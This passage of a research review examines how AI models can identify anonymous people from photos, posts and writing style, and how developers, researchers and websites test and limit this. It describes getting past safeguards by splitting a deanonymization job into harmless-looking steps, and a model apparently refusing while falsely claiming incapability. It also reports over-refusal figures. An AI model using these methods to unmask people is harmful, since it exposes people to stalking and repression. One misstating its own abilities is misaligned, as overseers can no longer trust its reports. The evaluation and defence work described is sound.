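Even a high refusal rate can leave a gap. OpenAI's o3 refused 95% of adversarial requests to identify someone in a photograph. If a user could make ten independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed 40% of the time, since

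1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The true figure could be higher or lower, because real attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse the same photo every time, but a determined user can also learn from each refusal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes the same approach to images. Its test pairs pictures with disallowed requests and measures the share of safe responses. The main test of written requests uses examples from real conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates therefore don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

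The card also reports tests of how well refusals hold up against prompts designed to defeat them. The fixed set of these prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. A model that resists them might still comply when a user tells a persuasive story about a lost relative, and only a test that included such stories would show this.

Another set of tests in the card measures how often the model leaks private data. The model worked in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software, where ambiguous instructions gave it chances to disclose data by mistake. Astra's rate of disclosure was 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.8% and Astra's barely changed, at 4.5%. A model that leaked nothing in these tests could still infer private information, such as where a stranger lives,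 without opening a confidential file.

Anthropic has a refusal test aimed more directly at the problem. It describes a "tracking and surveillance suite" of multi-turn conversations in the system card for Sonnet 5. This format suits the subject because someone looking for a former partner may ask for one harmless-looking fact at a time. Anthropic had updated the suite to keep up with new kinds of misuse, and it reports that Sonnet 5 performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6 on the company's safeguard tests overall.

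Refusal tests are much less useful for open-weight models, which users can retrain to comply. Capability tests are a better guide to what a malicious user could get from these models.

### Anthropic's tests of finding people

Anthropic's September 2026 evaluations are the clearest example of a developer measuring what models can infer from incidental signals. The tests on photographs and tweets, described earlier, were half of a programme on military and intelligence work. The other half tested whether models could write flight software for simulated drones.

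The programme follows the steps an intelligence agency or army takes to pursue a target. The first step is to *find*, or identify the people, accounts or vehicles that matter, which includes linking accounts. The second is to *fix*, or establish where they are at a particular time, which includes locating photographs and homes.

Anthropic argues that much of what protects people from this kind of attention "is not secrecy so much as cost". This is practical obscurity from the searcher's point of view. Cheaper analysis would let small groups do work they could not afford before. It would also help governments that already hold far more data than their analysts can read.

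Another, more immediate reason for the evaluations was that Anthropic's threat intelligence team had caught people using its models for surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic wanted to show how much the models could contribute to such work and why it needs to block it. The company says it has built new filters to do this, though the only ones it describes specifically are for weapons requests.

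Anthropic also tested open-weight models, because safeguards at a few companies can't contain the ability if open-weight models come close to the best commercial ones. It found that the Chinese open-weight models were behind the frontier but still good enough at identifying targets to be a concern.

In these capability tests, models regularly tried to identify an anonymous Twitter user when asked only where the user lived. A refusal test based on explicit requests for a name would miss this behaviour.

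Anthropic published the results without connecting them to its scaling policy. The models it tested were already available, and the published account includes no score that would delay a release or require a safeguard. The company promises to keep monitoring these abilities but gives no schedule.

The drone tests come closer to a formal threshold than the tests on people. Anthropic's scaling policy lists weapons development as a field where automated research could upset the global balance of power, although Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now. The policy doesn't list a field for surveillance. But Anthropic also quotes its chief executive's warning that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret, for drones and for "surveillance and repression", a view that puts surveillance among the gravest risks from AI.

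### Two invented protest movements

The account-linking test consists of 200 tasks set in two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. A language model wrote the posts and messages of invented people who used several of four platforms (WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook). The model under test had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person, then sort the people into those with useful information, their close associates, and bystanders of no direct interest.

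Anthropic divided the tasks into 68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard ones. Difficulty depended on factors such as the number of accounts and how little evidence connected them. In the hard tasks, the people of interest also took more care to hide. This is useful because there is little evidence about people who are actively hiding, but the people in these tasks are invented and hide only in ways that a language model generated.

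The score for both parts is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high, but it weights them equally. Suppose there are 90 true links to find. One model proposes 50 links and gets 45 right, so its precision is 90% and its recall is 50%. Another proposes 162 and gets 81 right, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 90%. Both have an F1 of 0.64, but the first makes 5 false links and the second makes 81. This difference matters because a false link could tie someone to an account that isn't theirs, such as a protest leader's.

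Mythos Preview did best at linking accounts at all three levels of difficulty and came closest to the highest score the evidence allowed. That score is below 1 because some of the invented people left too few clues for anyone to link their accounts with certainty. Studies of real accounts usually can't separate a model's mistakes from missing evidence in this way.

The open-weight Kimi K3 roughly matched the best models on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on hard ones. This suggests that careful people are better protected from Kimi K3 than careless people are, at least in this artificial setting.

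The models' scores were closer together on sorting people. Mythos Preview again came first and Sonnet 5 last, with Kimi K3 about level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in between. The order was different in the drone tests, where Opus 5 led, so a developer can't rely on one test of military or intelligence skill to predict the results of another.

The median task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours to read and much longer to analyse. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to produce its full assessment of a task that size. But Anthropic reports no scores for human analysts, so it isn't known how much accuracy a user would gain or lose by giving the work to the model. Anthropic acknowledges that no part of the programme measured uplift directly.

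It also acknowledges that the simulated posts were repetitive and sounded artificial. Repeated phrases could make accounts easier to link if one person's accounts shared them, or harder if everyone's did. Anthropic treats the results as a rough comparison between models, not as a measure of how well the models would do on real accounts. Lermen and colleagues' studies of Hacker News and Reddit are better evidence of real-world performance, even though the users they studied were probably easier to find than most.

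A more realistic test would have its own risks. Anthropic says it wants to be cautious about whether and how to test what models could do without the restrictions it placed on them.

### European rules and government testers

Legal requirements may cover risks that companies leave out of their own frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its updated framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the measures it uses instead, which include limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

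A year later, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a risk tier for harmful manipulation. The other three cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) says the framework shows how the company's practices align with a California law on AI transparency and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

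Those four tiers match the four risks that the EU code, as published in July 2025, requires its signatories to assess. Privacy isn't one of them, but the EU's AI Act counts large-scale harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk, and those rights include privacy and the protection of personal data. The code therefore also calls for developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to those rights. A developer could conclude that mass re-identification is one, but the code doesn't name a test for it, whereas the four listed risks nearly determine what to test.

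The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The card OpenAI published for the model has sections on the institute's work on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (whether people can detect when it doesn't). Neither tests what a user could learn about a stranger with the model's help.

The table shows which signals OpenAI and Anthropic report testing in the 2025 and 2026 documents discussed above. It omits Anthropic's surveillance suite, which isn't tied to one signal. It also doesn't cover Google DeepMind, government institutes or the International AI Safety Report, so "none found" applies only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

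| Signal and inference | Capability test | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph: where it was taken | Anthropic | none found |
| Posts: where the writer lives | Anthropic | none found |
| Posts and messages: which accounts belong together | Anthropic (simulated data) | none found |
| Photograph: who is in it | none found | OpenAI (o3) |
| Photograph: personal traits | none found | OpenAI (o3) |
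| Writing style: who wrote a text | none found | none found |
| Voice: personal traits | none found | none found |
| Typing sounds, motion readings and encrypted traffic | none found | none found |

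## How can these abilities be measured soundly?

To score a test of unmasking, researchers need to know who the people in it are, and they usually can't check this for people who are truly anonymous. Most therefore use substitutes, which tend to make the task easier than it is in practice. A test can also mislead if the model has already seen the answers, if it declines to give them, or if everyone in the test has a match to find.

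### Substitutes for anonymous people

One approach is to take people who have publicly linked two accounts and hide the link. Lermen and colleagues did this with their Hacker News users. They removed profile details that an online search would trace to the user, such as a personal website, but kept those that would lead to someone or something else, such as a colleague's name or a café.

If the researchers overlook a unique project name during this editing, the test becomes a simple web search, but if they delete too much, they remove clues that a careless anonymous user would have left. The bigger source of bias is that people who publish such links aren't trying to hide.

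Splitting one person's history into two artificial accounts works for anyone who has posted enough, even if they never linked to anything. But the halves come from the same account, so they are more alike than a person's official and secret accounts would be. In the 2012 blog study, accuracy fell from 20% to about 12% when the classifier had to match two different blogs by the same person.

Lermen and colleagues also had to drop 83 Reddit users because a model refused to summarise their comments, citing inappropriate content. The number is small, but people who post such content may have more to lose than most if someone identifies them.

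Researchers can check answers about simulated people because they decide who owns each account. Using simulated people also puts nobody's privacy at risk. Anthropic used them in its account-linking test, where the main weakness was that the writing was artificial. Simulated people also lack the records that others create about real people, such as staff pages and race results. Unless researchers invent those too, they can use simulated people to test account linking but not searches of the open web. Lermen and colleagues say it isn't clear how to build realistic synthetic data for deanonymization.

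One argument that the methods probably generalise is that they worked in several different set-ups. This support is weaker than it sounds because hidden links and split histories both tend to make people easier to find, so two high scores could share the same bias.

The most convincing tests use people who really were anonymous and check the guesses with help from someone who already holds their names. Desai and colleagues could score guesses about 15,136 conference reviews because one of them had co-chaired the conference's programme. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court played a similar role in the study of court rulings. But few such records exist, and each set covers a narrow group of people.

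### Checking for memorisation

Anthropic's test of finding homes from tweets used a dataset that had been public since 2010, so the models could have seen the coordinates in training. To check, Anthropic gave them only the dataset's pseudonyms for 185 users and asked where those users lived. The median errors were between 800 and 2,000 kilometres. Always guessing New York City would have given a median error of 677 kilometres for the same users. In the main test, where the models could read a week of posts, the best median error was about 20 kilometres.

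This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised most of the collection, but it has two limitations. A model might recognise the wording of a tweet even if it didn't recognise the pseudonym. A median also reveals little about a minority of users. A model that had memorised one home in ten would still have a poor median, and the most worrying result in the main test concerned only the 8% of users whom at least one model placed within a kilometre of home. Counting how many of the 185 each model placed that closely would have been more informative.

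Web search gives a model another way to find a stored answer. Anthropic therefore blocked any search that contained a pseudonym or a run of words copied from a post, and found no attempts in its logs to locate the dataset.

Another solution is to use material that is newer than the model. Desai and colleagues counted only texts published after a model's release as completely safe, because later stages of training may include text from after the stated cutoff. By this standard, 28% of their public texts were too old for testing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Newer texts also become unsafe over time, since the next generation of models may train on them. Private material lasts longer, because researchers can reuse the conference reviews with later models, provided that nobody publishes them and the companies running the models don't train on them.

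Removing a suspicious clue is an easier check. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi tested the model on an unpublished text about writing a program to play the game Goofspiel. Järviniemi had published code for that game in January 2026, the month the model's training data ended, so the game alone might have been enough to identify Järviniemi. But the model still named Järviniemi in all six attempts without the paragraph about Goofspiel.

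Järviniemi also tried a text with almost no information in it, a single sentence about a discussion with the writer's mother. When Opus 4.7 gave a name, the most common one seemed to be Scott Alexander. A test that included Alexander's writing would need to allow for this, because the model would sometimes guess correctly without using the text.

Hidden-link tests are especially vulnerable to memorisation because the links were public before the researchers hid them. In the main tests by Lermen and colleagues, the users had put their LinkedIn addresses on their Hacker News profiles. Lermen and colleagues think that most models' training data includes Hacker News but not LinkedIn, so a model could have seen the link itself during training.

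Their main argument against memorisation is that more reasoning improved the results, but reasoning also helps models recall rare facts. In the LinkedIn test, the improvement appeared only at very high precision. With low reasoning effort, the system found 55.0% of accounts at 90% precision, compared with 54.2% with high effort.

Lermen and colleagues add that memorisation would make little difference to the victims, since many social media sites are in the training data. That is a fair point about harm to people whose posts the models have already seen, but memorised answers can't be used to predict how well a model would identify new users.

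### Ability and willingness

In April 2026, Opus 4.7 identified several writers from unpublished text. After Anthropic released Opus 4.8 at the end of May, Stevens repeated the experiment with prompts as close as possible to the earlier ones. Opus 4.8 refused much more often, and when it did guess, it never named Stevens. Another writer had to press it over four rounds before it gave any names, and the first twenty were all wrong, although Opus 4.7 had identified that writer from the same text. Yet Opus 4.8 had earlier identified the same writer from a different 500-word sample.

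Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, because its reasoning sometimes came close to the right answer before it declined to give a name. Its refusals also included claims that it was incapable of the task, though earlier models could plainly do it. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that unnecessary refusals fell substantially overall, though it also mentions a tendency towards "over-elaborate refusals".

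Honesty training could have had the same effect without anyone intending it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says early testers found Opus 4.8 more likely to flag uncertainty and less likely to make claims it can't support. A few paragraphs give little support for naming a stranger. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review that collects test results and users' reactions, reports that some people found the model equivocated too much. Such caution could explain why the model refused to guess, but not why the guesses it did make were wrong.

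Opus 4.8 may also be worse than Opus 4.7 at recognising writers. A general decline is unlikely, since Opus 4.8 did better on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, but it did worse on a simulated business and on a test of spatial reasoning. Chance may have played a part too, since Stevens's results with Opus 4.7 had already changed sharply within a day.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the public reports don't give enough information to tell them apart. Anthropic could learn more by testing a "helpful only" version of the model, its term for one without safeguards. If that version named writers whom the released model wouldn't, the released model still had the ability. If both versions failed, the ability had probably weakened, although honesty training might also affect the helpful-only version.

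In Anthropic's hacking tests, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most tasks when both ran without safeguards. The two performed about the same once safeguards were added, so testing only the released version would have hidden the improvement.

Persuading the released model to answer is a poor substitute. Evaluators can test whether instructions for a machine work, but a name is harder to verify if they don't already know who the author is. A long argument meant to persuade the model may also contain hints that lead it to guess a particular kind of person.

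The Opus 4.8 result, whatever its cause, did not carry over to Opus 5.5. By September, Opus 5.5 could name the reviewer for about half of the conference reviews, and it declined very few requests in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

Refusals also depend on how people reach the model. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and through the programming interface that developers use. The model gave no answer for 323 comments (26%) in Claude Code, but for only 14 (1%) through the programming interface. A refusal rate measured in one product therefore may not hold in another.

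The tool can also distort results in the other direction. In an early run, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when it attributed a text the account holder had written. The researchers then used the programming interface for nearly everything, so the model couldn't see whose account it was.

A model may give no answer because it refuses or because it can't tell. Across the study, Fable 5.2 gave 162 written refusals or answers of "anonymous", and only 50 of them mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. Most of the "anonymous" answers cited a lack of evidence. Evaluators who count all of these as refusals may mistake inability for the effect of safeguards, while those who count them all as failures may underestimate what the model can do. Reporting refusals and uncertainty separately is better.

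Models also differ in how often they search for information. In Anthropic's tweet test, the Claude models used web search for more than 99% of users, while the open-weight Kimi K3 used it for 57%. Kimi K3's median error was smaller than Sonnet 5's but larger than those of the other three Claude models, and searching less often may partly explain why it trailed them. A user who told it to search every time might get more accurate results.

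Asking a model whether it can identify someone is easier than testing it, but less reliable. Opus 4.7 answered that it had no information about Stevens, then identified Stevens from a writing sample. Such denials are usually right, but Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the author for 1–4% of texts by people they had rated as unfamiliar. At that rate, a model could identify many people in a large population.

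### When most people have no match

In many published tests, everyone has a match in the data. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when some people don't:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the base rate, the share of people searched for who have a match. *T* is the share of people with a match whom the system identifies correctly (its recall), and *M* is the share of them it matches to the wrong person. *F* is the share of people without a match for whom it gives a name anyway. The top of the fraction counts the correct names, and the bottom counts all the names given.

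Suppose a system has *T* = 0.50, *M* = 0.03 and *F* = 0.02. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 searches.

| Base rate (π) | Right names | Wrong names, match exists | Wrong names, no match exists | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 300 | 0 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 30 | 180 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 3 | 198 | 20% |

The system is the same in every row. It looks reliable when everyone has a match, but when only one person in 100 does, four out of five names it gives are wrong.

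To reach 90% precision in the last row with the same *T* and *M*, the system would have to reduce *F* from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 3,900. Even if it gave no false names during testing, the evaluators would need to test it on about 11,600 people without a match to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low.

Some tests can't measure *F*. Everyone in the Hacker News tests had a LinkedIn page, so they can't show how often the system would name someone when there was nobody to find. The split Reddit histories did include people without a match, but Lermen and colleagues couldn't apply the formula to their strongest system. Its last step ranks all the proposed matches against one another, so adding people without a match would change the ranking of everyone else.

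An evaluator can't know which base rate a future user will face. If a company knows that one of 50 employees wrote an anonymous complaint and has writing samples from all of them, the base rate is 100%. For someone who checks a stranger's posts against a professional directory, it may be far below 1%. Readers could work out the precision for either case if *T*, *M* and *F* were published separately, but not from a single precision figure.

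### Calibration and cut-offs

A system can reduce *F* by answering only when it is confident, provided its confidence is informative. A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. On public texts, Fable 5.2 had an average confidence of 17% but was right 27% of the time, so it was underconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average confidence of the five models that Desai and colleagues compared, but was by far the least accurate.

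A model's underconfidence is fairly harmless to a searcher, who can accept answers at a lower confidence. High confidence in wrong answers is a bigger problem, because no confidence cut-off will separate the right names from the wrong ones.

Evaluators should choose the cut-off on one group of people and test it on another. A figure such as "45% recall at 99% precision" comes from searching the scored results for the cut-off that gives 99% precision. A real searcher has to choose a cut-off without knowing the answers, and may get lower precision than expected.

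The best way to rank guesses also depends on who is searching. For the split Reddit histories, having a model compare proposed matches in pairs worked much better than using a simple similarity score. But this method requires a large batch of matches, so it would suit a government looking for thousands of people. A stalker looking for one person would have nothing to rank. An evaluation that reported only the batch result would therefore overstate the risk from the stalker.

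### Baselines, uplift and cost

A model's score shows how dangerous it is only in comparison with what people could already do. In its simplest form,

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it,

for similar people with the same data and the same amount of time. The most direct way to measure this is a trial that assigns people at random to work with or without the model. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its sources of evidence on catastrophic risks, though its tests of finding people didn't include one.

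Researchers more often compare a model with an older program, and the details of that comparison can decide the result. Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix method for three tests. In the test on split Reddit histories, they gave it only a list of the forums each person had used, while their own system read the comments. In the LinkedIn test, they gave it a checklist of 332 attributes. Only the film test compared the matching methods on equal terms, because both received the same titles, ratings and dates. In that test, the new system found 2.8% of users at 99% precision, and the older method found none.

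Comparing methods on equal terms is the right way to find out which matches better, but it can understate uplift. A language model had extracted the film ratings from ordinary Reddit comments. Someone without such a model would have had to read the comments and compile the ratings themselves before they could use the older method.

Uplift should be measured against the best alternative the user could actually get. A stalker with a holiday photograph can use Google Lens but not PIGEON, a specialised photo-location system, because its developers withheld the weights. An intelligence agency may have its own classifiers and trained analysts, so the same model might improve its accuracy less, though the agency might still benefit from the model's speed.

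People in a human baseline should see the same material as the model, have the same search tools, and have a reason to try hard. Testing both novices and experts also helps. A model that outperforms novices but not experts gives an ordinary user a new skill. If a model matches experts at a lower cost, an organisation can use it to do more of what it already does.

Cost per attempt is easy to measure but can make a search look cheaper than it is. The average cost of each right name is

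cost per right name = cost per attempt / (π*T*).

If each attempt by the hypothetical system above costs $2, finding one correct name costs an average of $4 when everyone has a match, $40 when one person in ten does, and $400 when one in 100 does. In the last case, the searcher also has to check about five names to find each correct one. If a person does the checking, their labour could easily cost more than the model.

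### Testing whether models can build the tools

For typing sounds, motion readings and encrypted traffic, testing a general-purpose model on the raw signal may be misleading. When Weiss and colleagues gave GPT-4 the lengths of the pieces in a chatbot's reply, it almost never succeeded, while a small model trained for the task often recovered the topic of the opening sentence. A test of GPT-4 alone would have suggested almost no risk, but a user might ask a capable model to build the specialised model.

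There is a reasonable case for testing this, because it would cover a risk that direct tests miss and show whether someone without training in machine learning could now do what used to take a specialist. Anthropic's September 2026 programme has no such test. Its drone tests are the closest in form, because the model writes software and is scored on how well that software works.

The test score may overstate the uplift, however. Researchers have published these methods for more than twenty years, so a fair baseline would be a programmer using public work. Getting suitable data may also be harder than programming. Keyboard classifiers lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar laptops, so a tool trained and tested on keystrokes from one laptop could score highly but rarely work on a stranger. Testing on unfamiliar devices and people would be more informative.

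Such a test would also produce working surveillance tools. Evaluators could limit the danger by using recordings from volunteers, keeping the tools private and publishing only the scores.

### Consent, approval and withheld code

Tests on real people can harm them, even if the researchers only want to measure a risk. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues. The researchers chose not to run their system on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, and they published no names.

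They tried to identify scientists in the interviews that Anthropic had released, and noted in their defence that Li had already done something similar. This only partly justifies the attempt, because they estimate that they found 50% more matches than Li, so they probably identified some people for the first time.

Desai and colleagues relied on consent where they could. Four of the researchers and two doctoral students volunteered their own private reviews. The University of Maryland's ethics board approved the work on the much larger set of conference reviews. Hal Daumé, the former programme co-chair, scored the guesses locally and never sent the reviewers' names to the companies that ran the models. The team also restricted DeepSeek's model to hosts that keep no data, and used the other models under terms that rule out training on the texts. Without such precautions, a privacy test could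 put private text into a future model.

Testing a model on oneself, as Järviniemi did, avoids most of these problems. But people who volunteer to do this are often writers or researchers with a lot of public work, which makes them easier for a model to recognise. Asking for consent is also impractical when a test needs a pool of 89,000 candidate accounts.

Evaluators may also expose people unintentionally, as when models in Anthropic's tweet test tried to work out who the users were. The records of such a test can contain names that nobody asked for, so those records need the same protection as the original data.

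Researchers also have to decide what to publish. Lermen and colleagues withheld their matching code and processed data because releasing them would make it trivial to target people who really are anonymous. Desai and colleagues released their prompts, but not the private texts or the models' guesses about who wrote them. They reasoned that anyone can already paste a text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication.

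Withholding code makes mistakes harder to find. For example, outsiders can't run Lermen and colleagues' system to find out why its two reported recall figures for the LinkedIn test disagree. Daumé's arrangement suggests a compromise in which an institution that already holds private data could run other researchers' tests on it and publish only the totals. This would allow independent checks without giving anyone else the data.

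## What protects people when a model can draw the inference?

Finding a dangerous ability in an evaluation is useful only if someone can act on the result. A developer can restrict the model, a website can limit access to its data, people can disguise what they post, and the law can hold organisations responsible. Automatically rewriting posts has some of the best evidence behind it. It is good at hiding facts such as a writer's city, but much worse at hiding the identity of a well-known author. Controls on the model seem better at preventing accidental identification than deliberate misuse.

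### Telling a model not to identify people

Ko and colleagues tested whether a privacy instruction stops models from linking records. They gave three models pairs of small invented tables, one of them anonymised, in which exactly one person appeared in both. Some requests were for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Others were to find someone in both tables, or a particular customer. The table shows how often the models linked that person's records with and without the instruction.

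| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

Without the instruction, Claude 4.5 usually identified the person even when nobody had asked it to. The instruction nearly stopped this, but the models completed 5 to 10 percentage points fewer of the ordinary tasks. The drop was much larger when the request was to find a particular customer, with Claude 4.5's completion rate falling from 99% to 45%. Ko and colleagues call this over-refusal, but some of it may be appropriate under a privacy rule, since the task was to find somebody. Each figure in the table comes from 60 cases, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

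The instruction was in the system prompt, the set of instructions a company gives a model when building a product. It could stop a shop's data assistant from accidentally identifying customers, but someone who wants to unmask a critic can use the model through the programming interface and leave the instruction out.

Refusals that developers train into the model are harder to avoid, but they are rare for this kind of request. When Desai and colleagues asked models to name authors, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but for under 2% of texts.

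### Why misuse looks like ordinary work

Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably block deanonymization, because the system Lermen's team built works by summarising, searching and ranking, which all have ordinary uses. A forum moderator might ask for a summary of someone's posts, a recruiter might search for people who match a description, and a company cleaning up its customer list might ask whether two records belong to the same person. Someone trying to unmask an anonymous user could make all three requests, spread over several accounts or several companies' models. In the interview study, Li got past safeguards by dividing the job into steps that each looked harmless.

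Developers can also run misuse classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Because misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to summarise a person's posts is part of an attempt to unmask them, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers could avoid most of these false alarms by looking for patterns over many requests, but a person with a single target might have the answer before any pattern appeared.

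There is a little evidence of blocking in practice. Anthropic's service blocked Fable 5.2's answers for 24 of the roughly 3,100 public texts in the study by Desai and colleagues. Twenty of the 24 were journal peer reviews, so the filter may have reacted to their scientific content rather than to the request for a name.

Account bans have the same strengths and weaknesses as pattern detection. They can interrupt an operation that profiles thousands of people, as when Anthropic caught users doing surveillance work. But a company's ban reports can't show how many accounts it missed, and a banned user can open a new account or move to another provider.

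None of these controls applies to an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. How much this matters depends on the task. The open-weight Kimi K3 was not far behind the best commercial models at locating people's homes from their tweets, so restricting the commercial models would protect people only slightly. At identifying conference reviewers, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far behind Fable 5.2, so a safeguard on Fable 5.2 could protect many people until open-weight models catch up.

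### Limits on bulk collection

Websites can make it harder to collect the data that a model would search. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast programs can request user data, detecting automated copying (scraping) and restricting bulk downloads. They didn't test any of these, but their results on pool size give an idea of what such limits could do.

Suppose a site's limits let a searcher copy only a random tenth of the 89,000 accounts in the LinkedIn test. The researchers' fitted line predicts that the system would find 63% of the targets in that tenth at 90% precision, slightly more than in the full pool. But nine out of ten targets would be missing from the copy, so the system would find only about 6% of all targets. Limits on copying therefore protect people mainly by keeping their accounts out of the pool, and would protect them less from a searcher who knew which forum to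 copy.

Limits on bulk access do almost nothing for someone whose account a stalker already knows, because a person can read one account's history at normal speed. They also don't protect posts that others have already copied. Several large public archives already contained the Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used to test attribute inference. Stricter limits would also hinder researchers, archivists and moderators who need bulk access for legitimate work.

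### Rewriting a text to remove facts

Language models that can infer personal facts can also help to hide them. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model guess facts about a writer and explain its guesses, then had another rewrite the passages that led to those guesses. They repeated this for up to five rounds on comments from 426 Reddit profiles and measured how many facts GPT-4 could still infer.

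GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the facts from the original comments. A commercial Microsoft tool that blanks out names, places and similar details lowered this to 66.3%. Having GPT-4 rewrite the comments lowered it to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. GPT-4 did about ten points worse when it rewrote the text without guesses about the facts to work from.

The rewritten text was also more usable. In a separate test on synthetic comments, 50 people rated the readability of the rewritten text at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the Microsoft tool's output. They rated how well it kept the original meaning at 0.73, compared with 0.47. Additional rounds increased privacy but lost more of the meaning, and the rating for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

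Although GPT-4 still had an accuracy of 41.6%, the details that matter most for finding someone were much better hidden. After three rounds, it could name the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after the Microsoft tool. It could still name the right country 46% of the time, but that leaves millions of candidates. Some of the other correct answers were guesses based on stereotypes. For example, after the tool had removed every mention of the writer's sex, GPT-4 still guessed "female" because the comment was about lipstick.

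These results may not hold against newer models, which could notice clues that GPT-4 missed. Staab and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't guarantee protection against someone with background knowledge, such as a coworker who recognises an anecdote.

Protecting an account could cost far more than attacking it. The researchers put the cost of rewriting with GPT-4 at under 3.5 cents per comment per round. The very active Reddit users in Du and colleagues' study had written an average of 857 posts and comments, so rewriting that many over five rounds could cost up to $150. An attempt to identify a Hacker News user cost $1 to $4. Cheaper models narrow this gap. The open-weight Llama 3.1 70B did nearly as well as GPT-4, and people with suitable hardware can run it themselves without sending the original text to a company.

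### Hiding the author's style

Staab and colleagues tried to remove facts but did not address writing style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style less identifiable without changing the content, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 who had written them.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both, range | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
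| Public peer reviews | Both, range | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting prevented more than 60% of the correct identifications for private reviews but only about 10% for papers. A rewritten paper still has methods and findings that point to the people who work on them, and a rewritten story still has its plot. Only six people wrote the private reviews, so the large effect there may not be typical.

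Rewriting protected the people most at risk least. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories by writers it knew very well, and still did so for an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten.

A writer may be harder to identify when AI does more of the writing. A commercial detector classed 770 of the study's 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated, and the models identified the reviewer for 1–4% of these. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the rest. People who submit AI-generated reviews may differ from other reviewers, so the AI's style may not explain all of this difference.

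Readers may notice when someone uses AI to disguise their writing. In another part of the study, Fable 5.2 detected AI prose in 81% of texts that combined a person's ideas with AI writing or editing. An employer may find it easier to dismiss an anonymous complaint that reads like a chatbot's work, even if the disguise makes its author safer.

Removing a person's style from their writing also removes their voice. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 replace slang, cultural references and personal details in the tweet histories of 250 users with neutral wording. Two other models judged that 94.8% of the cleaned histories kept their meaning.

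The researchers then had Claude paraphrase one tweet for each user, with either the original or the cleaned history as a guide. Two judges chose whether Claude's version or the human-written one suited the user better. They chose Claude's 49.7% of the time with the original history and 13.0% with the cleaned one. The loss is clear, although the judges disagreed about its size. With the cleaned history, one chose Claude's version 22.4% of the time and the other 3.6%.

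The cleaning removed facts and references as well as style, so the drop doesn't measure the loss of style alone. Arefin and Hammad also didn't test whether the cleaned histories were harder to trace to the people who wrote them. Almost half still contained details of the user's personal life, so a user could lose some of their writing voice and still be identifiable.

### Altered photographs

People can protect a photograph's location by changing the image before they post it. One approach slightly alters many pixels to mislead a model, with changes that people barely notice. In *GeoShield*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that earlier methods of this kind often worked poorly on high-resolution images. They report that their method gave better protection with little visible change, even against models whose inner workings it couldn't use.

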